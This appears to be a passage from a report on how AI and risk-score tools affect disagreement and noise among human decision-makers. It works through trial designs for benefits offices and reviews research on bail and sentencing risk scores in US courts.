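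Before fitting the trees and matching the cases, the researchers removed about 18 per cent of the decisions because no simple rule could explain them. Removing them makes each magistrate look more self-consistent than the full record would. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the removed cases and traced every one to a form error, a charge outside the county, or details that the data did not contain. In one pair of family assault cases with the same charge, the magistrate released only one defendant because the other's assault was much more violent.

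## Random case assignment combined with access to AI

Suppose two caseworkers in a benefits office approved 20 and 35 per cent of claims before the office gave them an AI tool, and a year later each approves 28 per cent. By Fischman's bounds, they disagreed on 15 to 55 per cent of claims before and disagree on 0 to 56 per cent now, so the closer approval rates do not show that they agree more often.

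To measure how the AI tool affected the consistency of decisions, the office needs a comparison group of claims decided without the tool over the same period, and some claims that two people decided independently. Random assignment can supply both. Whether consistency rises or falls, and by how much, depends on how people use the tool's advice.

### How reliance changes the spread

When everyone moves the same share *r* of the way from their own view towards the tool's advice, identical advice reduces the spread of decisions, but advice that varies from person to person can increase it. For example, if caseworkers' own views of the right monthly payment for one family have a standard deviation of £10 and *r* is one half, identical advice reduces the standard deviation of their decisions to £5. If the advice varies independently between caseworkers, the standard deviation of their decisions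 rises above £10 when the standard deviation of the advice, *t*, is more than about £17.3.

This calculation assumes that everyone relies on the tool equally. Suppose half the caseworkers ignore it and half copy its figure, which is always £20 above the office's usual average payment. Payments by those who ignore it still have a variance of 100 and the copied payments have none, so the average variance within the two groups is 50. Each group's average is £10 from the overall average, which adds another 100. The total variance is 150, so uneven reliance on a consistent tool has raised the standard deviation from £10 to about £12.2.

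Both effects fit in one formula. If *h* is the standard deviation of people's own views and *d* is the distance between the tool's average advice and usual practice, then:

noise² = (average of (1 − *r*)²) × *h*² + (variance of *r*) × *d*² + (average of *r*²) × *t*²

The formula assumes that how much people rely on the tool is unrelated to their own view of the case. With *h* at £10, it gives these results:

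| How caseworkers use the advice | Advice | Noise in payments |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | None | £10.0 |
| Everyone gives it half the weight | Identical for all | £5.0 |
| Everyone gives it half the weight | Varies by £10 | £7.1 |
| Everyone gives it half the weight | Varies by £25 | £13.5 |
| Half ignore it, half copy it | Identical, same as usual practice | £7.1 |
| Half ignore it, half copy it | Identical, £20 above usual practice | £12.2 |

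Average reliance is one half in every row with a tool, so a survey that measured only the average could not show whether an office's noise had halved or grown.

The office may not be able to detect the added noise from its approval rates or average payments either. If the advice is £20 too high in every case, the people who copy it pay more than their colleagues on average, and that gap is level noise. But if the advice is £20 above usual practice for half the families and £20 below it for the rest, the people who copy it pay the same on average as their colleagues. They still differ by £20 on each family, so all the added noise is pattern noise.

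A fall in noise also does not show that decisions have improved. When everyone moves halfway towards advice that is £20 above usual practice, noise falls from £10 to £5, but the average payment rises by £10. If usual practice was right, the mean squared error rises from 100 to 125. If the advice was right, the office had been underpaying by £20, and the error falls from 500 to 125.

Specialists who label medical recordings have shown something like this shift. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who count brief disturbances in sleep recordings, a task on which human scorers agree poorly. In the most favourable arrangement, where they used a transparent AI tool to check their work, the spread between scorers fell from 47 to 35 per cent of the average count. Their average error against the scoring standard used to train the AI fell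 from 34.5 to 20.8 disturbances. But AI assistance did not measurably improve their accuracy against a consensus of human scorers. The scorers had apparently moved towards the tool's standard, which is an improvement only if that standard is the right one.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found a similar pattern among people who labelled ambiguous videos. On an index where 1 means identical labels and 0 means no more agreement than chance, pairs of people scored 0.67 with AI suggestions and 0.62 without. Their agreement with a six-person consensus was almost the same, at 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without. The extra agreement between pairs may have come from everyone moving towards the AI's suggestions, though the consensus is a weak check because it included each person's own labels.

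### A trial that measures disagreement

An office could measure all of this with a trial that adds a lottery for AI access to its usual rota. It would run as follows:

1. The office assigns claims to caseworkers by rota, within pools of similar claims that arrive in the same period.
2. A computer randomly assigns each claim to one of three arms: no tool, tool A or tool B. Caseworkers cannot change the arm or swap claims.
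3. The office runs both tools on every claim and stores their recommendations, but shows a caseworker only the recommendation that the claim's arm allows.
4. Before anyone opens the files, the computer draws a random sample of claims from each arm. The rota sends each sampled claim to two caseworkers, who decide it separately in the same arm and do not know about each other.
5. The office compares the share of double-decided claims on which the two caseworkers disagree in each arm.

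If supervisors chose which claims to double-decide, they would probably pick the difficult ones, which would inflate the measured disagreement. In the tool arms, each caseworker must put their own question to the tool, so that the trial includes the variation between runs of the tool and between wordings of the question.

The rota measures how much caseworkers' approval rates differ, and the double-decided claims measure how often caseworkers disagree on the same claim. Together they show how much of the disagreement comes from leniency. Suppose that approval rates differ by 8 points on average, but two caseworkers disagree on 30 per cent of double-decided claims. Differences in leniency alone would produce only 8 points of disagreement. Half of the other 22 points are reversals, in which the stricter caseworker approves a claim that the more lenient one refuses. The other half are claims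 decided the opposite way, which offset the reversals and keep the gap in approval rates at 8 points. Reversals therefore make up 11 per cent of claims. If a tool reduced the average gap to 2 points but left disagreement at 30 per cent, reversals would have risen to 14 per cent.

For payments, the noise is the variance between caseworkers deciding the same claim, and it can be calculated directly from the double-decided claims. It equals half the average squared difference between the two payments for each claim, because the difference between two independent decisions has twice the variance of one.

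The office should also send some claims to two caseworkers, one using tool A and the other using tool B. Suppose that two caseworkers disagree on 30 per cent of claims without a tool, on 12 per cent when they use the same tool, and on 40 per cent when one uses A and the other B. If half the staff use each tool, overall disagreement will be 0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.5 × 40, or 26 per cent. Giving everyone the same tool would cut disagreement by more than half, but using both removes most of that gain.

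When two caseworkers decide the same real claim, the claimant still needs one answer, so the office has to settle in advance whether the more generous decision stands or a third person chooses. Caseworkers may take unusual care over a claim if they know someone will check it, so the office should make claims that are decided twice look like any others.

If an institution cannot have each claim decided twice, a two-stage process can partly substitute for this. In the earlier example, two screening judges each let 15 per cent of refugee appeals through, and 48 per cent of one judge's appeals then succeed at the full hearing, compared with 38 per cent of the other's. The successful appeals make up 7.2 per cent of the first judge's caseload and 5.7 per cent of the second's, and the unsuccessful ones 7.8 and 9.3 per cent. If the hearing's result does not depend on who did the screening, the two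 judges must disagree on at least 1.5 + 1.5, or 3 per cent of appeals, although their approval rates are identical. Norris used both stages to show that judges disagree on at least 17 per cent of Canadian refugee appeals, 150 per cent more than existing methods had suggested. An office could apply the same reasoning to a screening stage with AI, provided that the people at the later stage do not see the tool's advice.

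### Tools as examiners with their own leniency

An office can measure the leniency of each AI tool, and of each version, just as researchers do for patent examiners. If a computer randomly assigns claims to tool A or tool B, the difference in approval rates measures how much the choice of tool changes decisions.

Tools can differ greatly in leniency. Using the prompt for their most lenient simulated patent examiner, Jang and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-8B granted 9 per cent of applications outright and DeepSeek-V3 granted 57 per cent. Leniency also depends on what counts as approval. Because Mistral Large often requested amendments, it granted fewer applications outright than the main model, but its outcomes were more favourable overall.

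Changing the standing instructions can also effectively create a new tool. In a further test, Jang and colleagues kept the same model but told their simulated examiners about supervisors' reviews and quality audits. Favourable decisions fell by 13 to 21 percentage points for the four moderate profiles, but by only 3 to 7 points for the most lenient and the two strictest. An office that edits the prompt halfway through a trial should therefore record the edited version as a new tool, and should not assume that the edit affects every decision equally.

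A tool's leniency is easier to measure than a person's in one respect, because an office can run two tools on every file, whereas nobody can observe how two judges would each have decided every case. Suppose tools A and B each recommend approving 300 of the same 1,000 claims, including 120 that the other tool does not. They disagree on 240 claims, or 24 per cent, and the office can calculate this rate exactly instead of estimating bounds on it.

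The stored recommendations also let the office estimate reliance. Suppose caseworkers who do not see the recommendations match them on 70 per cent of claims, and those who see them match them on 85 per cent. The override rate is 15 per cent, but this does not measure reliance, because staff would have made most of the recommended decisions anyway. The advice has changed 15 of the 30 decisions in every 100 that would have gone against it, so reliance is about one half. This assumes that seeing the advice never leads anyone to reject a recommended decision they would otherwise have made. Calculating reliance for each caseworker would show whether it is similar across staff or whether some copy the tool while others ignore it.

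These individual estimates need a lot of data. Thirty caseworkers and three arms make 90 combinations, so even 9,000 claims give only 100 for each, and chance alone could spread the approval rates by about 5 points. *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs* (2024) warns that researchers often drop examiners with small caseloads to make such estimates more stable, which can change what they are estimating. In this trial, dropping combinations with few claims might remove the caseworkers who are slow with the new tool.

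An office might also want to use the random assignment of tools to learn how approval affects claimants, as researchers have done with lenient and strict patent examiners. For that, the assignment must also affect people only through the decision, a condition Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues set out for examiners. A tool that produces faster decisions or clearer letters breaks this condition, because claimants in its group may do better even when the decision is the same.

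### How many claims to decide twice

Suppose that two caseworkers disagree on 30 per cent of claims without a tool and the office hopes that the tool will reduce this to 24 per cent. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of double-decided claims that each arm needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With 30 and 24 per cent, the formula gives about 855 claims per arm, or 2,565 for three arms. In an office that decides 20,000 claims a year, this adds about 13 per cent to one year's decisions.

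Detecting a fall in disagreement from 30 to 15 per cent would need only about 118 double-decided claims per arm, while detecting a fall from 30 to 27 would need about 3,550. A small office can therefore detect only large changes. If it finds "no significant difference" in a few hundred claims, the tool may still have removed a fifth of the disagreement.

Even 855 is too low, because that figure assumes double-decided claims are independent. An unusually harsh caseworker will disagree with colleagues on many claims, so 20 claims from one caseworker carry less information than 20 claims from 20 caseworkers. A common adjustment multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*, where *m* is the number of claims per caseworker and *c* is the correlation between results for the same caseworker. With *m* = 20 and *c* = 0.05, the requirement rises from 855 to about 1,670. This is only a rough guide,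 because each double-decided claim involves two caseworkers.

A trial also needs enough decision-makers. *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs* explains that the usual correction for similarity among one examiner's decisions works when there are many independent examiners. It works poorly in an office with a dozen caseworkers, even if they decide many claims.

### When reliance depends on how often people see advice

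In the trial above, each caseworker sees advice on about two-thirds of claims. If the office then buys a tool that advises on every claim, it can reasonably expect the same effect only if caseworkers' reliance on advice does not depend on how often they see it.

Court experiments have relied on a similar assumption. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in only some cases. It assumed that showing the score in one case did not affect the judge's decision in another. Imai and colleagues thought this reasonable because they had included only first arrests, so no defendant appeared twice. But the same judge decided every case and may have carried habits from one to the next.

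Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, modelled three ways in which a judge's response to one score could depend on how many scores, or which ones, came before it. Judges might follow scores more readily after seeing many of them, follow them less after getting more high-risk warnings than they can act on, or lose trust in them after seeing mistakes.

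An example with invented numbers shows how this can make a trial's results misleading. Suppose a judge who disagrees with the advice still follows it 20 per cent of the time if they have hardly ever seen advice and 80 per cent of the time if they see it in every case, and that this reliance rises linearly in between. Suppose also that following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants who must pay cash bail by 20 percentage points. A trial that gives the judge a score in half the cases would then find a reliance of 50 per cent and an effect of 10 points. If the court instead gave one judge a score in every case and another judge none, the first judge's reliance would be 80 per cent and the effect 16 points.

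Seeing advice more often could also affect consistency. If it raised the weight that judges gave to identical advice on the amount of bail from 50 to 80 per cent, the remaining noise would fall from half of its original size to a fifth, and the trial would understate how far a full rollout would standardise decisions. If warnings wore judges out instead, the trial would overstate the effect.

Raji and Liu applied their models to the Dane County data by assigning the cases, all decided by a single judge, to simulated judges. Changing how often each simulated judge saw the score altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but had little effect on the estimate for white men. These results assume that judges behave as the models do, which no one observed in real judges. Imai and colleagues had tested for spillovers between cases and found none, but Raji and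 Liu argue that the test could not have found spillovers in which a judge's reliance on the score depends on the share of cases that have one, because it reshuffled which cases had a score while keeping that share the same.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they gain experience with the tool. They propose randomly assigning decision-makers to four kinds of group: those who always have the tool, those who never have it, those who start using it at different times, and those who stop at different times.

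Comparing the groups in a single month, such as the sixth, separates several effects. Comparing people who have just started using the tool with people who have never had it shows the immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with new users shows the effect of habit. The sum of the two is the effect of having the tool throughout. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it has changed how they decide on their own.

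Wang and Baiocchi use these comparisons to measure the quality of decisions, but an office could use them to measure disagreement by having two caseworkers in each group decide the same claims. If caseworkers who lose the tool still agree with each other more than those who never had it, they have probably absorbed its standard. In that case, the trial that randomises claims could underestimate the tool's effect, because caseworkers who alternate between working with and without the tool may carry its standard into the no-tool arm.

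The difficulty with this design is the number of people it needs. A six-month trial has at least 12 groups: one that always has the tool, one that never does, five that get it in months two to six, and five that lose it in those months. In one set of simulations, where long use made people up to 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the tool, the design estimated the tool's overall effect better than randomising by case only with more than about 3,700 decision-makers. When long use added up to 20 points, about 175 were enough.

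Wang and Baiocchi accept that a simpler trial, in which each person either always or never has the tool, may suit small groups better. This design measures the effect of having the tool throughout but cannot separate the tool's immediate effect from the effect of habit. Chance could also put the more lenient people in one arm. An office that has used a rota for a year can reduce this problem by pairing caseworkers with similar past approval rates and drawing lots within each pair to decide who gets the tool.

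Their method also assumes that the tool does not change during the trial and gives one clear recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi note that large language models break these assumptions, because they write free text that depends on the user's prompts and can adapt to the user over time. An office can freeze the version and switch off the memory, but the results then apply only to the tool in that form. If the vendor updates the product during the trial, the claims after the update form a new arm, and the office can use the no-tool arm to check whether anything else changed then.

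### Other threats to the trial

Staff who have access to a tool may not use it. In a field experiment on child protection, workers were strongly encouraged to consult an algorithm but did not have to. *Better Together?* (2025) therefore estimates the effect of giving workers access, which is the effect an agency would get from adopting the tool on the same terms. It also corrects for a coding error that made some children's chance of being in the tool group depend on how many siblings they had.

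The effect of having access to an AI tool is a poor guide to the effect of using it. Researchers can often estimate the average effect on users by dividing the effect of access by the share of people who used the tool, but this does not work for disagreement, which depends on both caseworkers in a pair. Suppose that two caseworkers decide each claim, and each independently uses the tool on 40 per cent of claims. Both will use it on 16 per cent of claims, neither on 36 per cent, and only one on 48 per cent. If disagreement is 15 per cent when both use it and 30 per cent otherwise, overall disagreement falls only from 30 to 27.6 per cent, even though it halves when both use the tool. Detecting a change this small would take about 5,600 double-decided claims per arm. If disagreement rose to 36 per cent when only one caseworker used the tool, overall disagreement would rise slightly, to 30.5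 per cent.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who used an algorithm, argues that researchers should collect the algorithm's outputs and descriptions of how the advisers used them. It also suggests assigning advisers to students at random, which would help separate the effect of an adviser's discretion from that of the tool. Staff in the no-tool arm may consult a chatbot of their own, which would make the arms more alike than the office thinks. Use can also change after a trial ends. For example, people may rely on the tool less if it starts to produce more false alarms.

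AI can also end the random assignment that comparisons of caseworkers depend on. Suppose a lenient caseworker approves 80 per cent of strong claims and 40 per cent of weak ones, while a strict colleague approves 60 and 20 per cent. With equal numbers of strong and weak claims, their approval rates are 60 and 40 per cent. The office then introduces a triage tool that sends the lenient caseworker three weak claims for every strong one, and the strict caseworker the reverse. Both now approve 50 per cent, but their standards have not changed, and they would still disagree on at least 20 per cent of the claims of each kind.

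On 1 October 2020 the US patent office adopted a new automated system for routing applications to examiners, so researchers can probably no longer treat assignments after that date as random. Matching was not fully random before then either. *Patent examiner specialization* (Righi and Simcoe, 2019) found that examiners' applications were more concentrated in particular technologies than random matching would produce, even within narrow technical subclasses. More specialised examiners also granted fewer patents. An office that wants both AI routing and a way to measure its caseworkers can continue to assign a random sample of claims by rota.

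The mix of claims may change while the office introduces the tool. A recession may bring in more strong claims, or claimants may start to draft their applications with AI. These changes affect a no-tool arm that runs at the same time too, so the office can separate them from the tool's effect, which it couldn't do by comparing one year with the next. If the tool makes caseworkers faster, the finished claims in the two arms may still differ, because more of the difficult claims may be unfinished in the no-tool arm when the trial ends. The office should follow every assigned claim to a decision instead of counting only those finished by the closing date.

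Many institutions will instead introduce a tool office by office and compare the early adopters with the late ones. The order is rarely random, since offices that volunteer first may be better run. A common analysis can also hide an effect that grows over time. Suppose one office adopts the tool in January and another in July, and that in each office disagreement falls from 30 to 26 per cent in the first six months of use and to 22 per cent in the next six. In the second half of the year, disagreement falls by 4 points in both offices. An analyst who uses the early office as the comparison will find no effect, although the tool reduced disagreement in both. The analyst has to compare adopters with offices that have not yet started, and drawing lots for the order of adoption makes that comparison fair.

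## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

American criminal courts come closer than most offices to meeting the conditions for the trial described above. Many assign judges in rotation and record every decision, and some have given judges risk scores for about twenty years. Researchers have used these records to measure how unevenly judges follow the same score and, in one city, whether judges who depart from it do better or worse than the score alone.

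### What a risk score gives a judge

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the case ends. The judge can accept a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money (bail) or keep the defendant in jail. The main risks of release are that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Researchers call either event pretrial misconduct, and a risk score estimates how likely it is from the defendant's record.

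The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed one prominent tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It adds up points for nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and sex. The judge receives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, along with a warning flag for violent crime. A table converts these into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes a colour-coded version, from green for the least restrictive option to red for the most.

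Most risk assessment tools use fairly simple statistics, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges. When a tool adds up fixed points, the same recorded facts always produce the same score. But each jurisdiction sets its own table for converting scores into recommendations, so defendants with identical Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores can receive different recommendations in different counties.

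Cut-offs also separate people with nearly the same score. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) describes an earlier tool in Kentucky that court staff used to score each defendant from 0 to 24. They told the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). A defendant with 13 points therefore got the same label as one with 6, and a different label from one with 14.

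Judges can disagree with the recommendations. In Kentucky they make the first bail decision by phone in a few minutes, and to override a recommendation they only had to give the court officer a short reason, such as "flight risk". Everyone who handles a case sees the same advice, so its effect on consistency depends on how much each judge relies on it. If some judges rely on it more than others, the advice can increase noise.

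### How unevenly judges follow the same score

Kentucky and Virginia adopted risk scores to keep more low-risk people out of jail, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared average outcomes before and after. A 2011 Kentucky law made the score a mandatory part of bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The share of these defendants who were released before trial rose from 63 to 67 per cent, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Within a couple of years the rate was lower than before the reform.

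Virginia introduced its risk score at sentencing in 2002 to identify the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders. Judges could then give them probation, a community sanction or, in place of prison, a short jail term. Of the offenders eligible for scoring, 34 per cent received such an alternative before the change and 33 per cent after it.

The average can barely change while judges become much more or less consistent with each other. Suppose two Virginia judges had chosen the alternative for 14 and 54 per cent of offenders, an average of 34. If they moved to 32 and 34 per cent, the average would fall to 33 and the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 2. If they moved to 3 and 63 per cent, the average would also be 33, but the gap would grow to 60 points.

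Stevenson and Doleac show how far apart individual judges were, but they don't compare the years before and after adoption. The research institute RAND later found a similar spread among bail judges. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) measured how often each judge released defendants whom the tool recommended releasing (*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*).

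| Setting | What the tool recommended | Least compliant judges | Median judge | Most compliant judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail (Stevenson and Doleac) | Release without money bail | Almost never followed it | 37% | Over 70% |
| Virginia sentencing (Stevenson and Doleac) | An alternative to jail or prison | About 20% | About 40% | Almost 70% |
| RAND's bail judges (Anwar and colleagues) | Release | Under 40% (15% of judges) | Between 40% and 70% | Over 70% (22% of judges) |

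Fischman's lower bound on disagreement implies that a judge from RAND's least compliant group and one from its most compliant group must disagree about at least 30 per cent of the defendants the tool recommends releasing, if the two judges see similar defendants. About one in fifteen pairs of judges has one judge from each group.

Judges' age, previous occupation and district helped predict how often they followed the tool, but half of the variation remained unexplained. That half may not be random, because a judge may hold firm views that no dataset records. To the defendant, though, all of the variation is arbitrary, because it depends on which judge hears the case.

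Compliance rates also don't separate reliance on the score from leniency. A judge who ignores the score and releases nearly everyone will "follow" nearly every recommendation to release. Researchers can distinguish such a judge from one who trusts the tool by looking at cases where the tool advises against release.

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts whether a defendant will return to court, and it recommended release without conditions for 88 per cent of people. Judges agreed with that recommendation in 83 per cent of misdemeanour cases, 51 per cent of non-violent felonies and 30 per cent of violent felonies.

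When the tool recommended release for non-violent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed it 72 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent in Brooklyn and 39 to 43 per cent in the other three boroughs. But Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people when the tool advised against it. They seem to have been more lenient for most charges, so their high compliance is poor evidence that they trusted the tool. Goh and colleagues say they cannot tell whether judges considered its recommendations at all.

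The boroughs also differ in ways unrelated to judges. The Bronx and Brooklyn still had the highest compliance after Goh and colleagues adjusted for charges, criminal history, demographics and year, but each borough's prosecutors have their own policies on what bail to request. Borough averages also don't show how much judges in the same courthouse differ.

Some departures follow a pattern across the city. Judges were less likely to release people with earlier convictions or without a settled address, although the score already includes both, so in effect they counted these facts twice. If every judge did this to the same degree, it would be bias relative to the tool, not noise.

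Decisions made with a risk tool could still be unfair. When the tool recommended release in violent felony cases, judges agreed for 43 per cent of white defendants and 26 per cent of Black defendants. About half of that 17-point gap remained after Goh and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

Reliance can also change over time. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) summarises later work by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that Virginia's judges changed their sentencing when the risk score was introduced, then gradually relied on it less. A trial that covered only the first year would have overstated the lasting effect.

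### Whether overrides carry information

A judge who overrides the score may know something important that the score leaves out, or may be reacting to something irrelevant. RAND's figures suggest that many refusals to release did little to prevent reoffending. The most compliant judges released more than three times as many defendants as the least compliant, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Because this comparison is between groups of judges, it does not show which overrides were right.

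In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a way to test individual judges' overrides of a risk tool's recommendations. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that contained the tool's scores and recommendation, the charges and some personal details. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

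Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For example, a judge might release 845 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 137 miss court or are arrested again. If about 117 would have done so had the judge released the 845 with the lowest risk scores instead, the judge's choices led to about 20 more cases of misconduct. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does would show no difference, whatever share they release.

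Some of the 845 low scorers went to jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Random assignment of judges provides an estimate. The city's judges work in rotating shifts, and those who cover the same kind of shift in the same period draw similar defendants. Some judges release nearly all the low scorers they see, so the misconduct rate among those they release is close to the rate the whole group would have had if released.

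To estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in a group of defendants were released, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate within the group against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They then extended a straight line through the points to a release rate of 100 per cent. The estimate was 13.8 per cent for defendants whom the tool recommended releasing (about 84.5 per cent of the total) and 14.7 per cent for all defendants. They repeated this for other score cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate under the tool's recommendations at every release rate that the judges had chosen.

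About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool at the same release rate. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the tool.

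These results depend on how well a straight line predicts the behaviour of people who were never released. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge in each group and assumed the least favourable outcome for the rest, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool.

Another objection is that the judges, whom the law in that city allows to consider only the risk of misconduct, may have worried more about violence than about missed hearings. Weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society made almost no difference, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse. The tests cannot correct for crimes that the police never recorded.

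Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if they were at least 90 per cent likely to do worse than the tool, and classed the rest as high-skill. Both groups overrode the tool at similar rates, for defendants with similar scores and similar records, so an office could not have told them apart by counting overrides. Experience, sex, race and political party did not predict skill either, though former police officers were less likely to be high-skill.

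The groups differed in how they used information that the score leaves out. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the tool also uses. The predicted decisions of the two groups would have led to almost identical misconduct. The high-skill judges made better decisions than the model predicted, so they had learned something useful from the rest of the report, while the low-skill judges made worse ones.

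Low-skill judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which strongly predicts misconduct. They were more willing than high-skill judges to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged as a threat by court staff, both of which do predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while high-skill judges used supervision and drug treatment more.

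Angelova and colleagues came close to measuring occasion noise in real decisions. They studied judges who had just heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Such a case has almost no bearing on the next, unrelated defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested. Even so, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts and then recovered. The whole fall came from low-skill judges, and it was 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 for white defendants.

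### What uniform compliance would remove

The same judges also disagreed a great deal while using the same tool. Adjusted for the shifts they worked, their release rates ranged from just above 70 per cent to more than 95 per cent. If those figures were exact, the strictest and most lenient judges would disagree about roughly a quarter of defendants, though chance exaggerates the range.

Judges with equal release rates disagreed too. The misconduct rate among defendants released by a judge near the top of the range was 6.6 points higher than for a judge near the bottom. Suppose two such judges each release 850 of the same 1,000 defendants, with misconduct rates of 13 and 19.6 per cent. The second judge has released about 56 more people who commit misconduct. As with the two judges who screened refugee appeals, they must disagree about at least twice that number, or 112 defendants (11 per cent).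 Part of the 6.6-point gap is chance, so the true figure would be lower. But the judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half well, so much of the difference is lasting pattern noise.

If the court required every judge to follow the tool's recommendations, both kinds of disagreement would disappear. The 2.4-point improvement would come from a milder change, in which each judge keeps the same release rate but releases people in order of their scores. Two judges who release 75 and 95 per cent of defendants would still disagree about 20 per cent of them. The change would end only the reversals, in which the stricter judge releases someone whom the more lenient one detains.

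If judges always followed the score, they would also stop making useful overrides. The report that judges saw in this city might note that a defendant had threatened a witness or showed signs of mental illness. The score ignores these facts, so the decisions would be uniform but would treat that defendant like anyone else with the same score.

The court could let only the better judges override the tool. That would probably reduce misconduct, but a defendant's outcome would again depend on which judge took the case. Fischman gives a similar example, in which adding a judge who is always right to a court that is always wrong makes the court more accurate but less consistent. The policy would also be hard to carry out, because Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify individual good judges.

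Another option is to add the information that skilled judges use to the tool itself. If a threat to a witness raised the score, for example, the tool would count it in every case, whereas before only a few judges had noticed it. This works only for facts that staff can record reliably. The court would also need to keep letting judges override some scores to learn which other facts matter.

At sentencing, it is harder to say which overrides are noise. A sentence may also serve to punish or deter, so a judge can have good reason to reject a correct prediction of reoffending. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, strict adherence to Virginia's tool would have made sentences for young defendants relatively longer. Youth generally raises a risk score, but many judges treat it as a reason for mercy. Their overrides would reflect a shared principle if all judges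 showed the same mercy, but would be noise if only some did. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found two bail magistrates whose rules gave opposite answers for most young defendants.

In some courts, judges can also make better decisions by overriding the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an analysis of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the PSA's recommendations led to more errors than the judge's unaided decisions, largely because the tool recommended cash bail too readily. The result from the mid-Atlantic city therefore may not hold for other tools and judges.

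Angelova and colleagues had many judges and comparable cases, which are two conditions of the combined design. But every judge had the tool throughout the period, and no two judges decided the same case. The study measures how noisy decisions were with the tool, but not how noisy they would have been without it.

### Scores with and without a recommendation

Kentucky's 2011 law made it possible to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of a recommendation. Judges could already hear whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 to estimate the recommendation's effect.

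She first found that decisions without money bail rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. She then compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cut-off, who were almost equally risky but about whom judges now received different advice. Because judges might already have treated the labels "moderate" and "high" differently, she subtracted the gap that existed before June 2011, which left an effect of about 40 per cent.

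The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the effect might have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimated that judges had already used the level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she estimated the effect of the recommendation alone at 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off.

This is much larger than the four-point rise in releases that Stevenson and Doleac found, but the outcomes measured are different. Some defendants can pay their bail, so when a judge stops demanding money from them, the bail decision changes but they are released either way. Albright also limited her data to offences for which police could make arrests both before and after the law.

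Her explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the legislature's advice. Suppose a judge sees a 10 per cent chance of misconduct, which would bring 100 units of blame, and puts the harm of money bail at 8 units. The expected blame is 10 units, so the judge demands money. If the recommendation cuts the blame for misconduct to 70 units, the expected blame falls to 7 and the judge does not demand money.

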